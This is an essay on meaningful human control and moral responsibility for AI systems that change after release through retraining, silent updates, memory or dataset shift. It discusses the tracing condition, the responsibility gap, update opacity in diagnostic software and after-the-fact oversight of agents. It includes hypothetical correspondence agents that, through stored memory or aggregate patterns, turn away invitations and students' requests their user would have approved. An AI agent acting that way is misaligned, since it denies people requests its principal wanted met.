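# AI systems that change after release and the human understanding that responsibility rests on

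## What tracing requires and how a released AI system can change

Meaningful human control is the relation between people and an autonomous system that leaves people morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Campaigners and governments adopted it as a principle before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a theory that would also cover civilian machines such as self-driving cars, and other researchers have since applied it to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. The aim of meaningful human control is to prevent responsibility gaps, which are harms that a machine causes but no person can fairly be held responsible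 for.

One of the theory's two necessary conditions is that somebody understands the system. Designers, testers and operators gain most of that understanding before the system goes into service. Many AI systems keep changing after that, through further training, replacement by a newer version or information stored during use. The people who understood the system at its release may not understand it after these changes, and it is unclear whether they can still answer for it or who should have kept up with them.

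### The two conditions

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to a room's temperature but not its humidity.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system understands, or is "in the position to understand", two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world. The second is that others may legitimately direct moral reactions such as blame at this person because of what the system does and the role the person occupies. Veluwenkamp (2022) reads the condition as also requiring that the person has the cognitive and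 physical capacities the role demands.

Tracing requires one person to both understand a system and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one has both the knowledge and the willingness to answer, so there is a responsibility gap. An unannounced change to an AI system can easily produce the same split, because the engineers know about the change but the customer who accepted responsibility for the system does not.

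### Where the idea of tracing comes from

Philosophers used the word "tracing" for ordinary human conduct long before anyone applied it to machines. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may be unable to control the car at that moment, which would normally count as an excuse. But the driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink, made knowing that driving would follow and that an accident might result. If someone else had tampered with the brakes or slipped a drug into the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead of the driver.

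According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, responsibility is derivative when some condition for it fails at the time of the act but was met at a suitable earlier time. Derivative responsibility therefore depends on what the person knew at that earlier time. Manuel Vargas has objected that in many supposed cases of tracing, the person did not know enough even then. Timpe (2018) replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that the problem is much smaller when the knowledge requirement is examined more closely.

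In the driver's case, the person who made the choice is also the person who crashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend the idea to outcomes that involve many people and a machine. Their example is an airliner's collision avoidance system. Pilots defer to it by default in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. A pilot has a duty to inspect this working environment before entering it, or to have others do so. If he neglects this duty and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the neglect. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed and the pilot did not, responsibility traces back to that person instead. They conclude that designers must build systems that users can inspect without undue difficulty.

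The pilot's check is useful only if he flies with the system that he or the inspectors examined. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the software overnight and tells nobody at the airline. The pilot and the inspectors have done their duty, but if the manufacturer's own staff have not studied the new software properly, nobody in the chain understands the software now on board.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the second source of the tracing condition from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible only for decisions that come from a mechanism they have made their own. Someone who knowingly relies on a coin toss to settle an important matter, for example, cannot blame the coin afterwards. To own a mechanism in this sense, a person must see that its decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects, and must base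 both beliefs on suitable evidence. These two beliefs became the two halves of the tracing condition. The condition has no separate clause requiring evidence, but that requirement matters a good deal for a system that changes, since tests of last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's.

### How close the understanding has to be

The words "in the position to understand" make the condition easier to meet than if it required actual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that philosophers disagree on whether blame requires awareness at the time or only the capacity to gain it. The condition's 2018 wording leaves room for the second view, so an engineer who could test a modified system tomorrow but has not yet done so might satisfy it.

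It is less clear how far this extends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not accept a merely formal opportunity to understand a system. They list what a general would have to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it complies with the law of war in that particular place, how robust its software is against tampering and how well its operators are trained. They conclude that an official procedure requiring this assessment does not show that commanders can carry it out. By the same reasoning, an operator is hardly in a position to understand a change if neither the operator nor their employer had any sign of it, even if the employer could in principle have asked the supplier.

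The definition also does not specify when the person must have understood the system. That person can be anywhere in the "design history or use context", which could mean someone who understood the system years ago. Elsewhere in the same work, however, the requirement covers every action of the system, including those that follow a change. On this stricter reading, somebody has to understand the system as it now is. On the looser reading, understanding at release still counts after the system changes, which is plausible for small changes but much less so for large ones.

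### From training to use

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and together they determine what the model produces for a given input. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error in the model's output over an enormous number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, which includes fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. They alternate between refining and testing until the results meet their specification. Their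 design-time understanding is what they and the first operators know about the model at that point. Because this understanding comes largely from tests of behaviour, it is most reliable for the version they tested.

People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and access to the web. A company may offer such a system through its own website, or let other companies send requests to it from their software. It may also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and the model is then called open-weight.

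In what follows, the provider is whoever builds and supplies the system. The deployer puts it to use, like a bank that bases its customer service chatbot on another company's model. The operator is the person who works with it, such as the bank employee who takes over when the chatbot fails. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, and a deployer that alters a system enough may take on the provider's duties under European law.

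These layers make it harder to say what the person in the tracing condition is supposed to understand. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that the 2018 account is about clearly identifiable systems, such as a drone or a tank. A chatbot that combines a supplier's model, a customer's instructions and a third party's search engine has no such clear boundary, and each part can change independently.

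### How a system changes after release

Continual learning, or continued training after release, alters a system's weights while people are using it. The provider, or a deployer that runs the training itself, chooses the procedure, but the particular changes depend on the data the system encounters, and no one decides on them one by one. The people in charge of the training know that the weights are changing, but they learn how the system's behaviour has changed only if they keep testing it. An operator may learn of a change from a surprising result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite continuous learning in open and changing environments as a reason why nobody can precisely predict the behaviour of such systems over time.

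Replacement by the developer is more deliberate. The provider trains the model further, or compresses it so that it costs less to run, and puts the result into service in place of the old version. Somebody at the provider decided to do this and normally has test results for the new version, while deployers depend on what the provider tells them. Many providers offer both a general name that always leads to the current model and a pinned version, a dated copy that customers can keep using. A deployer who chose the general name may therefore receive a new model without doing anything. A silent update is a change to a deployed system that nobody tells its users about.

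*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how much outsiders could learn from the public documentation of nine providers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eight kept public release notes, but these covered launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two of the nine explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running. One rater did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Even when a provider announces a replacement, users may be unable to say why the new version answers the same input differently, a difficulty called update opacity.

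A deployer that fine-tunes a model chooses the examples and knows why it wanted the change. But it may know little about the model it started from, and its operators may hear only that the tool has improved. The provider can see that the training took place if it ran on the provider's computers, but will normally never find out if the deployer downloaded an open-weight model. Written records can be too vague to show what changed. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) gives an invented log entry for a medical system, which records that staff fine-tuned the model on recent hospital data and incorporated new clinical guidelines. An auditor could not tell from this entry whether the original weights had changed, whether the change was permanent, or whether the model had learned the guidelines or merely looked them up in a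 file, and so could not tell whether the system needed to be retested.

Stored information can also change a system's behaviour while its weights stay the same. Persistent memory is information that a system saves from past use and consults later. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose that this agent also had a memory, and that after she turned down two interviews it stored a note that she does not speak to journalists. A month later it declines an invitation she would have accepted, although no engineer has changed anything. She could have known about the note only by reading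 the memory, if the provider lets her see it, and the provider would ordinarily have had no reason to read it.

Other changes alter the software around the model but not the model itself. A provider or deployer may rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, tighten a content filter, connect a new tool or send some requests to a cheaper model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applied content filters by default that OpenAI's own service did not, so the same model behaved differently depending on where a customer bought access. The team that makes such a change knows about it, but people who watch only the model can easily miss it. Deployers might also prefer such changes for legal reasons. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), they could steer a model with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that they had made no substantial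 modification, though the effect might be the same.

Finally, the world can change while every part of the system stays the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would do well as long as new photographs followed that pattern, and would fail once people began to photograph their huskies in winter. Engineers call such a mismatch between training data and later data "dataset shift". Nobody makes or announces this change, and operators are often the first with a chance to notice it, provided they have another way to check the answer. Some researchers propose freezing a model's weights as a remedy for changes in the model, but this would not prevent dataset shift.

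### Understanding beforehand and reconstruction afterwards

When a changed system causes harm, two questions need answers, and people often confuse them. One is whether anyone understood the changed system before it acted. The other is whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards which version acted and who approved it.

Good records and human understanding can each exist without the other. A company might number every version and record every approval, while the manager who signed had seen no test of the new version and had no idea what it would do. An investigator could identify that manager within minutes, but the tracing condition would not be met unless somebody else in the chain had the understanding the manager lacked. Conversely, a researcher in a careless laboratory might have studied a version thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it, while there is no log of whether that version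 or its successor was running on the day of the accident.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing requires that there always be people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as a means of finding someone to blame after an accident. This goes beyond the everyday sense of "traceable", which suggests record-keeping. Records made after the decision cannot supply such people, though they do make it possible to check whether there were any.

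None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the version answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Such verification seems technically feasible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from the model's files, and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who has noted the hash can later confirm that the model in service is identical, bit for bit, to the one she tested. Providers may well keep equally good records internally. But a hash establishes only which files ran, so reconstruction also requires a separate record of who approved them and on what evidence.

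Baum and colleagues divide oversight of AI agents along similar lines. Before the agent acts, the person in charge sets its rules and values and specifies when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises those terms for the next task. They regard tracking and tracing as more demanding for agents than the theory's first formulations implied. They hold the person answerable for the result even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This reasoning works when the agent she instructed is the one that acted. If the provider replaced the underlying model in between without telling her, she could have taken precautions against the possibility of a change, but hardly against the effects of this one.

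## The 2004 argument that no one answers for a machine that keeps learning

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which argues that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns during use can fairly be held responsible for everything it does. His examples were lifts, a Mars rover, a cancer test and a robot dog, but the reasoning applies to any system that keeps changing during use. If it is sound, what people knew about a system at its release cannot make them responsible for what it does later.

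### From control to the gap

Matthias starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies, typically in an operating manual, what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results as long as it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything else. The specification may just be common knowledge, as it is for a candle. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases the responsible party is the one who had control, and the person who lit the candle had control over its normal burning because she knew what candles do and could decide how to use one.

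The argument then has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. To control a machine, she must know enough about what it will do to choose her own actions accordingly.
3. A machine that changes its own rules during use comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
4. Neither of them therefore controls what it does, and since there is no one else to hold responsible, no one is.

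Matthias applies this to the lifts in an office tower. Lift systems that learn traffic patterns were already in regular use when he wrote. He describes a building with ninety floors and sixteen lifts that hosts a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, then stop when the conference ends. A program that the manufacturer had fixed in advance could not adapt this way, so the system has to learn in the building. It does so by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and adjusting to the results, and some of those actions will turn out badly.

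He then imagines that such a system leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and the financial loss is considerable. The manufacturer can say that the lifts have changed their program's parameters since installation to suit the building. It might even be able to prove that the average wait will eventually approach the shortest possible one, but it could not tell from this how long a particular passenger will wait on a particular day. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay, because it could neither predict nor prevent it. The building's managers presumably only ran the lifts as intended. The manufacturer had designed the lifts to change, but no one knew how they had changed.

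Matthias argues that in ordinary software every error is the programmer's, and someone can locate and fix it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to improve, so its designer must permit them. An inspector looking into one of those mistakes would not find a programming error.

Part of the difficulty exists even with a neural network that never changes after release. Nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading its weights, and engineers can only feed it test inputs and observe the output. The test results for such a network stay valid as long as it meets the same kind of data, whereas results for the lifts describe the system as it was on the day of the test. Matthias writes that engineers cannot fully check what a system that keeps learning has stored, even indirectly, because it is always changing.

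Matthias accepts that some harms have no culprit. If a technician on Earth steers a rover through a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such harms far more common, in places such as homes and clinics, while people go on looking for someone to hold responsible. He sees only two options, to stop using such machines or to face the responsibility gap, and he considers the first unrealistic.

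### Paying for the harm and explaining it

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that nobody can fully predict a learning machine. They examine a mathematical guarantee called "probably approximately correct" learning, under which a program will very probably learn a rule close to the right one. Even where the guarantee applies, it limits how often the program goes wrong but not how disastrous the rare errors will be. Engineers more often rely on testing a trained program on new examples. But good results are evidence about later use only if the examples are representative, and no test can establish that.

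Marino and Tamburrini reject the first step of the argument, because people already answer for harms they did not control. Parents may have to answer for damage their children cause, owners for their pets and factory owners for their workers. Producers answer for injuries from their goods on the principle that whoever takes the profits should also bear the costs. Marino and Tamburrini therefore think society should decide which kinds of damage from learning robots it will tolerate and who should compensate the victims.

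This shows that a society can always find someone to pay, which is mainly a matter of liability law, but not that anyone is to blame. Marino and Tamburrini accept this, since they say the gap concerns only moral responsibility and propose to bridge it with a different kind of responsibility. Meaningful human control is about moral responsibility, so the original problem remains.

Their example of parents supports more than a duty to compensate, however. They write that parents answer for their children when they fail to provide adequate education, care or supervision. People don't expect a mother to predict everything a growing child will do, but they do expect her to keep an eye on him as he changes. If the makers and owners of learning machines have a similar duty, they could be at fault for no longer paying attention to a machine, even if they could not have predicted what it did.

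Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, denies that technical complexity alone can create a responsibility gap. Engineers, funders, regulators and customers all influence which machines come into use and in what form. Johnson points out that a society can decide to put an unpredictable machine into service without also deciding to accept that nobody will answer for it. She understands responsibility here as accountability, in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences if it is inadequate. The law, professional codes and the expectations these have created already make engineers accountable to the public in this way. Her main reason for keeping people accountable is that it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

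Matthias anticipated part of this objection. He argued that societies need learning machines because simple programs that engineers can verify cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis. Even if that is true, not every aspect of a machine's behaviour has to be open to change. If the manufacturer had added a fixed rule that no call may go unanswered for more than five minutes, the lifts could still have adapted to the conference, and the executive would have made his meeting. Johnson likewise says that designers can keep some aspects of a machine's behaviour under human control and leave others free.

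Whether Johnson's reply succeeds depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias gives two meanings: a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or others may rightly resent, blame or praise her. Johnson shows that people can owe explanations for machines they do not control, but she does not show that it would be fair to blame them, and fairness was Matthias's concern. Even the explanations may be of little use. If the lift company's engineers have not examined the lifts since installing them, they can say only that the lifts learned something, but not what.

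### Tracing the harm to the decision to release

Tracing makes it possible to blame someone without giving up the requirement of control. The drunk driver is responsible because he decided to drink, and the lift company could likewise be responsible because it decided to sell lifts that would go on learning. The company had full control over that decision, even though it had none over the lifts on the day of the executive's meeting.

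Matthias comes close to this view in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. On the tracing view it is the main point, because the driver's responsibility for the crash also comes from a different, earlier act.

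In another footnote he argues that statistical knowledge is no help in assigning responsibility, because even if 97 per cent of lifts operate within one per cent of their best performance, this does not rule out errors. But the drunk driver also has only statistical knowledge. Although he does not know that he will hit anyone, and would probably get home safely on most nights, he knows that he is raising the risk, and this is enough to blame him.

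The comparison is limited because the driver was wrong to take the risk and the lift company may not have been. Shorter waits every day could justify an occasional long one. If the company weighed this properly and took sensible precautions, then nobody is to blame for the executive's loss. The same is true of the rover in the sandstorm and of any accident that happens despite due care, so this gap is not peculiar to learning machines. Tracing identifies a person whose decision others can examine, and the examination may clear her.

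*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) reports Matt King's view that recklessness or negligence can fully explain the responsibility of people like the drunk driver, without tracing. For a machine that changes after release, tracing and King's account both lead back to the same decision and depend on what the person should have known when she made it.

### How much the person must have foreseen

Manuel Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that this knowledge is often missing. One of his examples is a middle manager called Jeff the Jerk, whose superiors tell him to lay off some long-standing employees. He does it rudely and inconsiderately, because that is how he treats everyone. At fifteen, Jeff had noticed that the boys who were popular with girls behaved like jerks, and he set out to become one. Within a school year he no longer had to pretend. It did not occur to him that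 he might one day dismiss people cruelly, and nobody could have expected it to at that age.

Most readers will think that Jeff is responsible for how he treated the employees. But in Vargas's example, Jeff's character had taken over by then, and his younger self could not have foreseen this outcome when he chose that character. If so, philosophers must give up tracing, revise what they think a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible for less than they suppose. The fifteen-year-old Jeff is like the developer of a learning machine at release, and the adult's conduct is like what the machine does after years of further change.

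In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), Fischer and Tognazzini first question whether Jeff really lacked control. Acting without reflection is not the same as being unable to act otherwise, and people ordinarily assume that even a confirmed jerk can rise above it. Even if he did lack control, they argue, whether he could have foreseen the outcome depends on how it is described. At fifteen Jeff could not have foreseen that he would dismiss these particular employees on that day and in that manner, and it would be too much to expect him to foresee that he would dismiss anybody. But he could foresee that he would treat some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk, and they think this is enough to hold him responsible. In the same way, a person who gets drunk is answerable for what he does that night, although he cannot know beforehand what it will be.

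Vargas had considered this answer and suggested changing the story so that the boy thinks of his new manner as "cool" and does not see its bad side. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he should still have expected to hurt people. They also hold that it is enough to foresee that something might happen. In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home after a football game and a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece into the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He could not have foreseen that he would drop her this time, but he could have foreseen that he might, because throwing children into the air is risky.

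As Shabo (2014) notes in *More Trouble with Tracing*, their answer to the case of Jeff depends on finding the right description of the later conduct. This makes it vulnerable, because anyone can make an outcome foreseeable by describing it broadly enough. The lift company could not have foreseen that this executive would wait for half an hour on this day. It could easily have foreseen that the lifts would change in some way, but that description doesn't identify any danger. It could also have foreseen that the lifts would sometimes leave a passenger waiting far too long while they tried out new patterns. This last description seems the right one for assigning blame, because from it the company could have worked out what to guard against, for example with a limit on waiting times. A responsible person must therefore be able to foresee the kind of harm that a change may cause, which takes more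 than knowing that the system will change but doesn't require knowing exactly how.

Matthias's robot dog shows how this test could divide responsibility. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, a toy that Sony sold from 1999, which can modify its way of walking. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around a flat it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, and leaves the reader to answer. The parents may have known only that the toy could learn new movements. The manufacturer knew that the robot would experiment with its gait to perform better, and that people would use it in homes with children. It could have foreseen that the robot might move fast enough to hurt someone, and could have limited its speed. So the manufacturer seems responsible under this test, while the parents probably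 are not.

The test is harder to apply to systems that can change in many ways. Engineers can list most of what could go wrong with a lift, but a general-purpose system may cause a kind of harm that nobody thought of when it was released. In that case, either nobody is to blame for the harm, or releasing a system with so many unknown dangers was itself reckless.

However, release is seldom the last decision anyone makes about a system. Jeff's younger self had no way to watch the man he would become, but the people responsible for a lift are separate from the thing that changes, and each day they in effect decide to leave it running. A half-hour wait that was unforeseeable in January may be foreseeable in June, after passengers have complained about several waits of fifteen minutes. Fischer and Tognazzini's version of the requirement allows for this, since responsibility can trace to any earlier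 time when the person could foresee the outcome and control whether it happened. For a changing system, that time may be as recent as last week, if someone could have found out what the system was doing by then.

### Whether someone must understand the present version

A change to a system has different consequences depending on whether the tracing condition demands actual understanding or only the ability to gain it.

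If human control requires someone to actually understand the version now running, it also requires re-understanding, the work of regaining that knowledge after a change. Whenever the lifts change in a way that matters, the condition fails until somebody has studied them again. The condition concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, and these do not change with every parameter. If every small adjustment counted, no continually learning machine could ever meet the condition, and Matthias would be right about all of them. After a week in which the software has altered thousands of parameters, an engineer can still know that the lifts answer every call within five minutes, if she has checked. She has to find out whether anything she relied on has changed, but she does not need to know what each adjustment did.

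If it is enough that someone could understand the present version, humans keep control after a change even when nobody examines it. Responsibility then doesn't depend on anyone actually understanding the new version, and a person who neglected to do so has to answer for that neglect. Fischer and Tognazzini reason like this about Paulina, another of Vargas's characters, who freezes in terror when an alligator attacks her two-year-old son in a park on her first visit to Florida. They doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him, but say that if she is, it is because she neglected to find out about the local wildlife before the trip. A building manager who receives monthly records of the lifts' behaviour and never opens them is in a similar position, because he could have known about the long waits.

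Even if control requires actual understanding, an engineer who stops examining the lifts is still responsible. She no longer understands them and could claim that they are no longer under her control, but her responsibility traces back to her neglect, as it would for a pilot who skipped his inspection. A careless person is therefore responsible on both readings.

The two readings give different verdicts even when everyone has been careful. Suppose the lifts change overnight and strand a passenger at eight in the morning, an hour before the engineer's daily check. If control requires that someone understand the present version, the lifts were outside human control from the change until the check, though nobody had done anything wrong. If it requires only that the engineer could have understood them, the lifts were under control all along, although no one knew what they would do. The second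 verdict is hard to accept when the harm is serious, because it implies that a hospital could have full control over a machine that changed an hour ago and that no one has looked at since.

The 2018 wording supports the more lenient reading, but the purpose of the condition supports the stricter one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who will prevent harm, and someone who could have understood a system but did not will prevent little. A reasonable compromise is to accept the ability to understand as sufficient, but only if the person learns of the change and has the access, skill and time to examine it before it can do serious damage. A conscientious person with these means would normally understand the new version anyway. How soon she must do so would depend on how much harm the system could cause in the meantime.

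### Who owes the checking

The pilot's duty to inspect his working environment is an example of what van den Hoven calls a meta-task responsibility. Besides doing their task, operators must check whether the system allows them to do it as they morally should. Designers must keep such checks feasible, which makes them responsible for enabling operators to be responsible. A designer could therefore be at fault for leaving an operator unable to meet her responsibilities, even if the machine posed only a reasonable risk.

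Both duties extend naturally to systems that change, though neither was formulated with such systems in mind. The operator has to check the system so that it does not prevent her from doing the right thing. If the system has changed, her earlier check no longer protects her, so she has to check again. The designer's duty must also continue, because a manual that was accurate at installation does not help an operator examine a system that has since altered itself. She needs notice of important changes, records of recent behaviour and some way to test the system before she relies on it.

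There are several reasons to place most of the responsibility on the maker of a system that keeps learning. The maker chose to let the system learn in use, knows the learning procedure best, and makes money from the result. Marino and Tamburrini cite this last reason for holding producers responsible. Johnson cites Michael Nagenborg and colleagues, who argue that, as a matter of professional conduct, engineers must answer for artificial agents even when they cannot control them.

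But the maker cannot do everything. Matthias observes that as the programmer's influence over a learning machine decreases, the influence of its surroundings grows, and the people who work in those surroundings know them best. The lift company may not know about a conference on the 34th floor, but the building's manager does, and he also hears the complaints. It is fair to expect him to notice such things and report them, but not to analyse a neural network. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about drivers who use assisted cruise control. They call for research into whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do their part, and for new training and licensing where they are not. If the maker changes a system without telling the operator, the operator has no reason to check it again, and responsibility for what follows moves back to the maker.

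Matthias doubted that people could supervise such machines at all. Some have more information than their operators, and others act too fast, like software controlling sixteen lifts. Today's AI agents present the same problem, and Baum and colleagues agree that nobody can follow an agent's individual actions without defeating the purpose of using it. They propose instructing the agent beforehand and inspecting its actions afterwards, which does not require anyone to keep pace with it. In their example, an agent handles a professor's correspondence, and there is a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, however, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have approved this, and she can discover it only by looking at the whole week. The agent has not changed, but the same inspection could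 alert her if it had.

Baum and colleagues also set conditions for such inspections. The records must be in a form the professor can realistically read, so a million automatic justifications would not be enough. Her corrections must take effect soon enough to matter for the next round. If current systems cannot meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues say, people should postpone high-risk uses until the systems can. Matthias had assumed that society could not wait. That may be true of some medical uses, where the alternative is no diagnosis at all, but it is much less convincing for an assistant that answers email.

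They are cautious about blame. After a harm, even one she could not foresee, the professor first owes an account of her reasons. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither show that her instructions were right nor offer a good excuse, such as ignorance that she could not reasonably have avoided. If the agent failed to follow adequate instructions because of a fault in its design, the provider must answer too, and both can be fully answerable for the same harm. Their position meets Matthias's demand for someone who can explain, and blame still depends on fault, as he thought it should.

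If no one could have foreseen a harm, even with proper checks, there would still be no one to blame for it. The student who missed her supervision would still have a claim to an answer, and Baum and colleagues say she keeps that claim even if the professor cannot work out why the agent turned her away. In that case the professor may be able to offer only an apology.

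## A diagnostic system that changes while doctors rely on it

Diagnostic software offers advice, and a doctor decides whether to follow it. Over months of use she learns when to trust the advice and when to rely on her own judgement, and using the software safely depends heavily on this knowledge. An update can make that knowledge out of date overnight, even if it makes the software more accurate.

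### The same findings and a different diagnosis

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters three findings about a patient into a diagnostic system. She accepts the system's diagnosis and treats the patient accordingly. After the provider updates the system, she sees a second patient whose symptoms and medical history match the first patient's in every relevant respect. She enters the same three findings and gets a completely different diagnosis.

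The provider knows that it changed the system, but the doctor may not. Even if she does, she can't tell whether the update corrected an error or introduced one. She should follow the new diagnosis and perhaps call the first patient back if the update corrected an error, but ignore the new diagnosis if it introduced one. A newer version may be better on average but worse for these particular findings.

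Hatherley calls this difficulty update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why the current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. He treats it as a special case of inference opacity, Anders Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a model gives the output it does for a given input.

A doctor can often partly make up for inference opacity, or not knowing how a system reaches its diagnoses, through experience. For example, she may notice that the system has been right about elderly patients for a year. After an update, she has no experience with the new version and still has no explanation of its diagnoses.

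Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) add in *Update Opacity* that the doctor needs to know enough about the change to decide how far to rely on the new output, but doesn't need a complete causal account of it. She may lack this knowledge because nobody recorded the change properly, or because the record is too technical for her to use or somewhere she can't reach in time. A doctor in an emergency department may be entitled to read the update documentation but have no realistic chance of doing so. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a merely formal opportunity of this kind is not enough, so she is hardly "in the position to understand" the new version.

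Hatherley considers the objection that these concerns apply a double standard. Senior colleagues change their minds without announcing it, and committees revise treatment guidelines for reasons that many doctors never learn. He replies that unexplained changes by people cause problems too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent and unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a doctor can ask a colleague why their advice has changed, and a colleague's judgement rarely shifts dramatically because of one small piece of new information, whereas a model's output can. A single system may also influence millions of decisions.

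His reply is convincing for colleagues but less so for guidelines, since a doctor cannot question a document either. A revised guideline is easier to accept because it normally has a date and a committee that can publish its reasons. The comparison suggests that providers of diagnostic systems could, at a minimum, also date their changes and publish their reasons.

### Two hospitals with the same system

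In Hatherley's second scenario, the doctor works at two hospitals that both use the system. On the same day, she enters the same findings at each and gets two different diagnoses. The diagnoses differ because each hospital has been updating its own copy with data from its own patients; neither copy changed between her visits. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) call change over time diachronic evolution and difference between copies synchronic variation. Every updated system changes over time, but copies come to differ only if they learn from different data, or from the same data in a different order.

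Differences between copies are harder to notice, because both have the same name and may have gone into service on the same day. The doctor's experience at one hospital is a poor guide to the copy at the other, and so are the provider's tests. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that regulators would have to monitor every copy, which would be expensive, and that having more copies makes it more likely that one will go badly wrong. The tracing condition also becomes more demanding, since somebody has to understand each copy. A patient who changes hospitals may also face different risks from what looks like the same treatment.

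Hospitals can keep their copies identical through federated learning, in which they train a shared model together while each keeps its patient records on its own computers. This requires investment in equipment and common data formats, which some hospitals may be unable to afford. Some patients may also receive worse care, because diseases and side effects occur at different rates in different populations, and a single model for everyone may suit the largest group best or suit no group well. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore see a conflict between consistency and local accuracy. If a hospital chooses local accuracy, someone has to test its copy on local patients, and the hospital cannot leave this to a provider that knows only the shared starting version.

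### Why providers keep updating

Never changing the system would avoid these problems, but a frozen model also becomes less reliable when the world around it changes, as the classifier that mistook snow for wolves did. Hatherley describes three ways in which dataset shift happens in medicine. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring a different pattern of disease. Or a celebrity may announce that she has a rare condition, which leads many more people to ask their doctors about it, so that the mix of patients no longer matches the training data.

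Each of these also makes the doctor's knowledge out of date, because she learned a frozen model's strengths from last year's patients. Leaving the system alone therefore protects her understanding only while the patients, equipment and records stay roughly the same.

Hatherley distinguishes three ways of organising updates:

| | How often the provider updates | How it watches performance | How it collects new data |
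|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Infrequently | When users complain or during an occasional audit | As needed |
| Dynamic | Regularly, in separate steps | All the time | As needed |
| Continuous | Regularly, in a loop with the monitoring | All the time | All the time |

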